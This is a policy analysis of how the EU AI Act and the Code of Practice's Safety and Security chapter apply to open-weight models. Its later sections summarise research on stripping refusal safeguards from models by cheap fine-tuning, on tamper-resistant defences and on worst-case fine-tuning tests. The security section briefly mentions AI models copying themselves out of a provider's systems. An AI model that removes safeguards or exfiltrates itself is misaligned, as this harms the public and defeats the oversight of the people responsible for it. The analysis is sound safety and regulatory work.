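# Open-weight models under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

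## Why do the systemic-risk rules apply to openly released models?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Every provider of such a model has some documentation and copyright duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the large-scale harm those models could do. Independent experts completed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter sets out one voluntary way to meet these extra duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers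 through its AI Office.

Many developers publish their models for anyone to download. The AI Act exempts some of them from part of the paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk.

### Weights and licences

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture can run the model on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further, to add skills or remove safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Developers who instead offer access through a website or a programming interface keep the weights on their own servers, where they can monitor how people use the model and withdraw it if needed.

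Whether a model's weights are published is separate from its licence, which determines what people may do with the files once they have them. Under the AI Act, a free and open-source licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model is open-weight, but its licence required any company that had more than 700 million monthly users at the time to ask Meta for separate permission. A developer can also release its training code under an open-source licence and withhold the weights.

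Chapter V's duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies even if the model is free or the provider is based outside the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository for download on the EU market counts as placing it on that market. The provider is then the developer, not the repository's host. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

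### The open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the law as amended to 27 July 2026, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to "downstream" companies that want to build the model into AI systems, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

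Article 53(2) exempts providers from the two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative on the same conditions. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission explains that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

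The guidelines are strict about which licences qualify. A provider loses the exemption if its licence:

- limits the model to research or non-commercial use;
- forbids redistribution;
- demands an additional licence above a certain number of users;
- requires separate commercial licences for particular uses.

Llama 3.1's user threshold is on this list. A licence may still require attribution or require people to share derivatives on the same terms. It may also bar uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate. A provider also loses the exemption by charging for the model. The Commission counts as charging both offering the model only on the provider's own advertising-funded site and, in most cases, collecting personal data in exchange for access. Providers may charge for optional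 support.

Article 53(2) then withdraws the exemption from the most capable models: "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." Article 54(6) ends with an equivalent sentence. The sentence in Article 53(2) restores the documentation duties. The duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk are in Article 55, which has no open-source exemption, so they would apply to an openly released model even without that sentence.

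The legislators gave their reason in recital 104, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, they did not consider transparency and an open-source licence "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance" once a model presents systemic risk. This fits the exemption's purpose. Published weights let outsiders inspect a model, which makes some documentation redundant, but inspection does not in itself reduce the harm someone could do with the model.

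Recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, calls early notice to the AI Office "especially important" for models that a provider plans to release as open-source, because the measures needed for compliance "may be more difficult to implement" after release. This shows that the legislators foresaw the problem and still applied the rules to open models, though they did not give it as their reason for withdrawing the exemption.

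### How a model comes to have systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build.

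The Act uses training compute as a proxy for these capabilities. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. This threshold still applies in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change it, and the European Commission's *Article 51* page still listed it in late November. The Commission can adjust the threshold, and must do so when necessary, as algorithms and hardware improve.

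A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that its model will reach it. Because providers plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run starts and to notify then if the estimate exceeds 10^25. For an open-weight model, the AI Office should therefore know about the model well before anyone can download the weights.

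The provider can contest the classification by sending arguments with its notification. It must show, usually with actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. Because the level of the "most advanced models" rises over time, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that it still trails well behind the leaders. The Commission does not accept that a model escapes classification because its provider has mitigated the risks. The duties continue until the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the arguments.

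The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

### Two worked examples

For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the guidelines offer an approximation:

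training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that the model reads. The factor of six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, nearly four times the threshold.

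The first Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Because it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, only about 32 billion of them are active for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Based on active parameters, its training compute is 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12), or about 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is less than a third of the threshold.

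Whether Kimi K2 exceeds the threshold depends on which parameter count is used. Putting the full trillion in the formula gives 9.3 × 10^25 operations, far above the threshold. The guidelines define the parameter term as the total number of parameters, but they give the formula only for dense models, not for mixtures of experts. Their more general rule is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations performed in each pass. Inactive parameters add almost nothing to that count, so the lower figure, based on active parameters, is the better reading.

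Both calculations cover only the main training run. The legal measure is cumulative and also includes later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even samples the developer discarded. It excludes the compute used to train a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one is distilled. A distilled or sparse model can therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold for the presumption, in which case the Commission would have to rely on the capability test itself or on designation. Llama 3.1 and the first Kimi K2 have since been superseded, so the figures illustrate the method rather than the current market.

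### Modified models and excluded markets

Once a model's weights are public, other people can modify it, which raises the question of who is legally responsible for the modified version. The European Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, anyone who uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify a model becomes the provider of the modified model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A modifier who exceeds the applicable threshold for such a model takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

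The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach this level at present. It justifies the threshold by reasoning that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can be expected to foresee smaller changes. Compute is also an imperfect measure of the change in systemic risk, because a short fine-tuning run that removes a model's safeguards could change that risk considerably while using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the person responsible for such a change as a provider. However, in its published answers to common questions, the Commission describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above the one-third threshold.

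A developer can also try to stay out of the EU. If it releases a model elsewhere and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the original developer is normally still the provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including integration into products for the EU, the company that brings the product to market becomes the provider instead. A small European firm could therefore take on duties designed for the developer of a frontier model. A licence with such a ban would also be hard to call free and open-source, since it denies some people the right to use the model.

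### The four duties and the Code's legal status

The text of Article 55, which a law firm reproduces in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, adds four duties to those in Articles 53 and 54. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
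- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

In the European Commission's view, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks lasts for the model's whole lifecycle, from the start of the main training run through its availability and use, so publishing the weights does not end it.

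The Code of Practice translates these duties into specific commitments. Signing it is voluntary, and some large developers have refused. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers. Even full adherence does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act. Only harmonised European standards can do that. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

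Providers that don't sign the Code have the same duties. Article 55 requires them to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the provider's own measures with those in the Code, and warn that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to the model.

### Dates and fines

Chapter V of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to mitigate risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from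 the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus did not move that date (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The European Commission applies the later deadline to such a model's entire lifecycle and counts a provider's further work on the same main training run as the same model, so newer versions built on an old base appear to share the extra time.

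## What does the chapter ask of a provider that publishes weights?

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments, divided into measures, as well as a glossary and four appendices. Samwald, Bengio and their colleagues chaired or vice-chaired three of the Code's working groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired Working Group 3, which was responsible for technical risk mitigation, covering both the safeguards on a model and the protection of its weights. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

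All signatories make the same commitments under the chapter, whether or not they publish their models' weights. However, publishing the weights makes some commitments less demanding, some more demanding and some hard to carry out. This section uses the example of a signatory that plans to train a model with more than 10^25 operations and let anyone download the weights.

### Assessing the risks

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how it will manage systemic risk. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The Framework defines tiers of risk and describes the mitigations the company would need at each tier. Because the company publishes its weights, it has to find mitigations that do not depend on controlling the model, so it cannot rely on watching user accounts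 more closely at a high tier, as a developer that keeps its weights could.

It then identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider four:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Appendix 1.3.3 lists sources from which such risks can arise, including "release and distribution strategies," "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails," and the number, capacity and motivation of potential misusers. The list also includes a lack of transparency, which publishing the weights may reduce, so it creates no presumption that open release is dangerous. But the company must include its release plan in the analysis. It must also look beyond the version with safeguards that it means to publish, because the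 glossary defines "use" to include use by other people, and "model" generally covers versions with limited or no safety mitigations.

Openness first adds a lot of work at the testing stage. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators must draw out the model's full capabilities, with at least the skill of the misusers in the relevant risk scenario. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on their own data for as long as they can pay for the computing power, while attackers of a hosted model are mostly limited to prompts. The company's evaluators therefore have to fine-tune the model too. They must also consider the software and tools that people already attach to similar models.

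Appendix 3.3 covers tests of the safeguards, including under fine-tuning attacks. The more the release decision relies on the safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be. If the company can show that the model would be acceptably safe without them, it has little to prove about them. If it relies on the model refusing dangerous requests, it must find out how easily others can undo the refusals and estimate how likely that is to change. Attackers may invent better methods after the release, and the company cannot update the copies people already hold.

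The company must also let qualified independent evaluators test the model before release, with limited exceptions. Publishing the weights does not change this requirement, because outsiders who download them can test the model only after the company has decided to release it.

### Deciding whether to publish

Measure 4.1 requires the company to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. For the four risks above, it must define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities. When it applies these tiers, it must add a safety margin that allows for mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" and for the model becoming more capable after the assessment. Both are more likely once outsiders can train the model further, so an open release will usually need a wider margin.

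Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon will not be, it must first take measures to ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable". It can withhold the model, add mitigations and repeat the assessment, or restrict the release, for instance through the licence. A licence deters only people who care about breaking it, however. The company would not lose the AI Act's open-source exemption by choosing a restrictive licence, because its model is ineligible for the exemption anyway.

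The provider records its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and compare the model's risks with mitigations in place to those of the fully elicited model. It must also describe the limitations of each safety mitigation. For an open-weight model, an honest description has to include what happens when someone fine-tunes the model.

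The company must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it does not need the AI Office's approval to publish the model. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim version with the main justification. If the report is poor, the Office could still press for changes to a hosted model that reach every user, but three weeks after an open release, many people may already have copies that such changes would not reach.

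### Safety mitigations under Measure 5.1

Measure 5.1 requires signatories to implement "appropriate" safety mitigations, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. These must at least be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the measure gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples. Jailbreaking, which uses prompts to get around a model's safeguards, works on both hosted and downloaded models, but unrestricted fine-tuning requires the weights. The measure sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and the test is whether the remaining risk is acceptable under Commitment 4.

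Finally, signatories must choose mitigations "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". This could plausibly mean that providers of open models must do more, because attackers have more freedom, or less, because the providers have fewer tools.

The chapter gives eight examples of safety mitigations, none of them compulsory. The table sorts them by what remains of each once the weights are public, based on how each one works.

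| Example | After publication |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Its effect stays in the weights, but further training can supply the missing knowledge |
| Training the model to refuse requests | Its effect stays in the weights, but further training can remove it |
| Giving other people tools to reduce the risk | Still works, because it does not require control of the model |
| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as model identification | Work where the people running the model adopt them |
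| Quantitative guarantees about behaviour | Hold for the original weights, but for altered ones only if the guarantee covers alteration |
| Other emerging mitigations, such as making the model's reasoning transparent | Depends on the technique and on whether a modifier can train it away |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Works on the company's own service, but others can leave it out |
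| Staging access to the model | Ends when the weights become public |

The company therefore loses its most direct controls, monitoring and restricting access. Every copy includes the safeguards built into the weights, but anyone who has a copy can change them. Only testing can show how much fine-tuning these safeguards withstand.

Staged access includes "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The company could first offer the model through its own interface, perhaps only to vetted users, and publish the weights later if it finds no serious problem. This gives the company full control until it publishes the weights and produces evidence of how people use the model. That evidence is incomplete, though, because users of a restricted interface cannot try everything that people with the weights can.

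### Security duties that end with publication

Commitment 6 covers protecting the weights from theft, disloyal staff and accidental leaks. Until the model is released, the provider has the same duties as any closed developer. It must at least plan for a non-state attacker, which the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the provider. It must also guard against insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves to outside systems. Appendix 4 lists the protections, such as a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, and background checks on staff with access.

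These duties last until the weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". This is the clearest case in which publishing weights reduces the provider's obligations, since there is no point in securing a file that anyone can download. The glossary treats "model" as referring to the relevant version, so the duties appear to continue for any version the provider keeps unpublished, such as a "helpful-only" model trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones.

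One developer's release can also reduce another's duties. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with publicly downloadable weights. If a company publishes its model's weights, a competitor that keeps a somewhat weaker systemic-risk model on its own servers no longer needs to meet Commitment 6 for the weaker model. This is probably because a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download.

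The exemption can apply even if the open model does not come from a signatory and no one has found its risks acceptable. It leaves open how to compare two models when one is better at programming and the other at biology. The exemption affects only the Code, so the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 still applies and the competitor could not simply abandon its defences. Commitment 5 has no matching exemption, so the competitor must keep its safety mitigations even though its users could switch to the open model.

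### Monitoring without usage logs

Measure 3.5 requires the company to gather information after release on the model's capabilities and effects. Signatories must consider a list of 11 example methods but need not use them all. Most of these methods work without usage logs. The company can collect feedback, offer anonymous reporting channels, pay people who find faults and support independent research. It can search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use the model. It can also collect reports of people breaking the licence's restrictions.

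A company can log inputs and outputs only where it runs the model itself, although watermarks might help trace some text or images made elsewhere. Another example is monitoring hidden chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), but this expressly concerns models without public weights. If the company also runs a chatbot on its model, it must monitor the model there. Use of the chatbot may not represent use elsewhere, because people with harmful aims have good reason to run their own copy.

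Measure 3.5 also requires the provider to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. Public weights count as a form of access to the published version, whereas a closed developer would have to provide an interface, secure premises or hardware. Evaluators must also get access to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as the helpful-only version if one exists. The provider can offer that version through a restricted interface without publishing it. These access duties do not apply to a risk if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an accepted reference model for that risk.

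Under the glossary, post-market monitoring ends when the model retires from "being made available on the market". If a provider took the weights down, its monitoring duty would appear to end even if other people kept using their copies.

### Incidents and updates

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The company must send the AI Office an initial report within:

- two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
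- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

A suspicion of such a link is enough if it is reasonably likely to be correct. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from when the incident happens. This makes them achievable for an open-weight provider but also less protective. A closed developer may find an attacker's conversations on its own servers. The imagined company would more often depend on police, journalists, researchers or users for evidence, and might never learn that its model played a part. The company must look through such sources and tell downstream developers and users how to report incidents.

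The final report is harder to complete because the company must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that produced them, which may exist only on the attacker's computer. Signatories must provide this information only "to the best of their knowledge", so a gap is not automatically a breach. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, and until then the company must send updates at least every four weeks. Resolving an incident includes adopting measures to mitigate the related systemic risks, which is difficult when the cause is a copy the company cannot alter.

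The company must also update its Model Report if an incident, a new capability or anything else seriously undermines the original justification. If outsiders found an easy way to strip the safeguards the company had relied on, it would have to reassess the model. It must also update the reports for its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, including one for models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. An open model may not qualify for that exception even though its original file never changes, because new tools built around it can extend what it can do.

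If a reassessment found the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 would require the company to restrict, "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". It could delete its own files, ask hosting sites to do the same and stop offering the licence to new users, but it could not retrieve copies from private machines. Getting the assessment right before release therefore matters far more for the imagined company than for a closed developer, which can correct a mistaken release by switching the model off.

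### Why public weights do not make a safe reference model

Signatories that show a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model" for a particular risk may skip independent external evaluations for that risk. If they show this for every identified risk, they may also skip the six-monthly report updates.

A well-known open model might look like a natural reference, but Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions:

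1. The model was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or its provider has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report.
2. The signatory has sufficient insight into the model's design, capabilities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Public weights help only with the second condition, sufficient insight into the model, and may not be enough even for that. The chapter assumes a signatory has this insight into models it developed itself, and into others only if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, "including the model parameters". Weights alone do not show what training data the developer used or what it found in testing. Llama 3.1 405B is old enough to meet the first condition. A newer open model does not meet it if its provider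 never sent a Model Report, however widely people use it.

Appendix 2.2 may prevent the imagined company from using its own hosted model as the reference for an open release of the same model. The company would have full insight into the hosted model, but the appendix rules out the comparison if a known difference in affordances or safety mitigations could materially increase the risk. Giving everyone the weights may be such a difference.

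### How the wording changed between drafts

The chairs published three drafts before the final text. In the first, the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024), they proposed that measures might be "more or less specific and stringent" for some distribution strategies, such as open-sourcing. They also asked how providers could monitor open-weight models without major side effects for downstream users, and which incident responses would suit providers of those models. The draft already included the final text's position that security protections need not apply to openly released weights.

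The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) had the most detailed provisions for open models, including some concessions. The target share of staff research time for exploratory safety work was zero for providers that released only open-source models and 10 percent for other large providers. Signatories had to plan for taking a model out of service only "where not openly released". The final chapter contains neither provision, so the duty to withdraw or recall a model has no exception for open models.

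Other provisions in the December draft were more demanding than the final text. A company that released a model solely as open source would have had to enforce licence terms requiring licensees to evaluate the model within their own systems. Where it lacked other information about systemic risks, it would have had to use licences to get that evidence from the people deploying the model. Open-source providers would also have promised to keep monitoring a model after retiring it. Under the final chapter, signatories need only consider collecting information about licence breaches, and the chapter defines monitoring as ending when a model is retired.

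The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped numerical performance targets. It limited the security commitment to "unreleased model weights" and related assets, and required protection to at least level 3 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. In the final text, signatories instead set their own security goal, which must cover at least the threats described above. The exemption for models weaker than an open one appears in neither the December draft nor the March draft's security commitment.

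Both the December and March drafts opened with a principle that commitments "may need to be adapted" to the different tools available when developers freely release weights. They also acknowledged that open-source models had contributed to safe AI. The final chapter's recitals include neither statement. Both were drafting principles rather than commitments, so removing them did not remove an exemption, but open-weight providers lost a passage they could have cited to support a lenient reading.

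The safety requirements became more specific about attacks on released models. In the first two drafts, the provisions on safety mitigations did not mention fine-tuning attacks, which are now one of the two examples of adversarial pressure in Measure 5.1. The December draft suggested "starting with a closed release before any open release" as a way to stage deployment. The final chapter keeps this idea in its example of initially withholding the weights.

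The test for skipping external evaluation before release also changed. Under the December draft, a signatory with enough in-house expertise could skip it by showing that its model posed no additional risk beyond systemic-risk models already on the EU market. This was a form of marginal-risk test, which measures only the risk a release adds to what is already available. The final text instead requires comparison with a specific safe reference model, so the presence of a similar open model on the market is no longer enough.

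The deadline for the Model Report matters more for open releases than is apparent from its wording. The first draft required providers to send the report before deciding to put a model on the market. Some objected that this could turn into a requirement for approval, and the chairs moved the deadline to the time of release and only encouraged providers to submit the report two weeks earlier. The final text omits that encouragement and adds the possible delay of 15 business days.

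## Can the mitigation commitments be met once anyone can alter the model?

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as fine-tuning, so whether an open-weight provider can comply depends on what "sufficiently" means. The word has two plausible readings.

On the strict reading, a safeguard is not sufficiently robust if cheap fine-tuning can remove it, so a provider cannot publish the weights of a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards. On the contextual reading, the overall risk has to be acceptable, and durable safeguards are only one way to make it so. The provider could instead show that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, that the release adds little to what people can already obtain, or that a staged release revealed no serious problems.

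### What the text supports

The chairs added fine-tuning attacks to the provisions on safety mitigations only after the first two drafts, which favours the strict reading. So does Commitment 4, which requires a safety margin in case mitigations fail. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) recommend a similar rule as policy in *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They argue that developers should open advanced models only if they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks.

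However, the measure requires only "appropriate" mitigations, which must be both suitable and necessary. If a model could not do serious harm even with its refusals removed, the refusals are not necessary, and the fact that they can be removed is no reason to withhold the model.

Of the contextual arguments, the one from low capability has the firmest basis in the text, because Measure 4.1 ties the risk tiers at least partly to what the model can do. Staged release is one of the chapter's examples of a mitigation, but its protection ends when the weights become public. The argument from low added risk is the weakest, since the chapter has no general rule that a risk is acceptable because similar models exist. The two readings therefore differ mainly over models that would be dangerous without their safeguards, and for those models it matters how long the safeguards last.

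### How long trained safeguards last

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists earlier experiments that undid this training. One team did it to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred training examples. Even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken refusals.

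One person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result, so few people need the skill to do so themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Closed models have a similar weakness if their developers let customers fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise a model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Open and closed models therefore differ less in the cost of tampering than in what the developer can do to prevent or stop it. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can screen the training data, ban a customer or shut the service down, while the publisher of a model's weights can do none of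 this.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist tampering. Some use "unlearning", which aims to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Others train the model against simulated attacks so that later fine-tuning has less effect. Developers often reported that these defences, including several proposed in 2024, withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

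Independent tests have been less favourable. Casper and colleagues report that the best defence confirmed by outside testers withstood several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the weights. The units differ, since one step can use many examples, so the gap between claim and test is smaller than it looks. But defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Independent testers found that TAR, a prominent 2024 method, struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model worse at unrelated tasks.

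Unlearning has proved no more reliable, since fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported this in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review whose chair also led the Code's working group on technical mitigation. They called mitigation techniques for open-weight models "immature".

No safeguard can withstand unlimited fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues conclude that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". The strict reading therefore has to mean that removing a safeguard would cost more than the relevant attackers can afford, since no safeguard would pass if it had to be permanent. A few hundred dollars is clearly too little to stop them.

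### Filtering the training data

A model may be harder to modify for harmful use if it never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The researchers, most of them at the non-profit EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, removed documents related to biological threats from some models' training data and left another model's data unfiltered for comparison.

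Their filter first searched each document for suspicious terms. In one version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents so that harmless ones could be kept. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The stricter version, which used only the list of terms, discarded about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. The full attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors.

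That is still a small computing bill. The researchers think getting suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers, because the dataset they used and its associated tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much data a real attack would need.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They did well on a test of 1,000 questions when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, an added safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

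O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model. But human experts find and use such material better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

The result may also not hold for frontier models. The experiment used small, text-only models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and it tested harmless "proxy" knowledge with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI saw no clear benefit when it roughly halved the share of several biology datasets in the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss. The model did about as well on biology tests as a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Halving some datasets is a much weaker measure than removing a subject, so the two findings are compatible.

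Filtering seems to work best for specialised scientific knowledge that appears in few documents. It has done little against simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic text. It may be impossible to filter out the hacking knowledge that attackers need without also removing what defenders need. Filtering's main success therefore concerns only part of one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

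### Training a model for harm to find the worst case

A provider can also test how dangerous its model becomes once the safeguards are gone. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the larger of the two gpt-oss models and assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

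The team trained one version to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. For comparison, they used OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

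| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge about biological threats | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
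| Biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

OpenAI used its own "High" capability level as the threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded the altered gpt-oss was also below it, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

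This is an example of the contextual reading. OpenAI did not need gpt-oss's refusals to last, because it based its case on what the model could do without them. The test also resembles the evaluations that Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires, in which evaluators must match the skill of realistic misusers.

The test used small training sets and simple supporting software, and the team did not try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A better-equipped attacker might get more from the model, so the results are a lower bound on the worst case. They also apply only to gpt-oss and to the tools available in 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

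### What developers report doing

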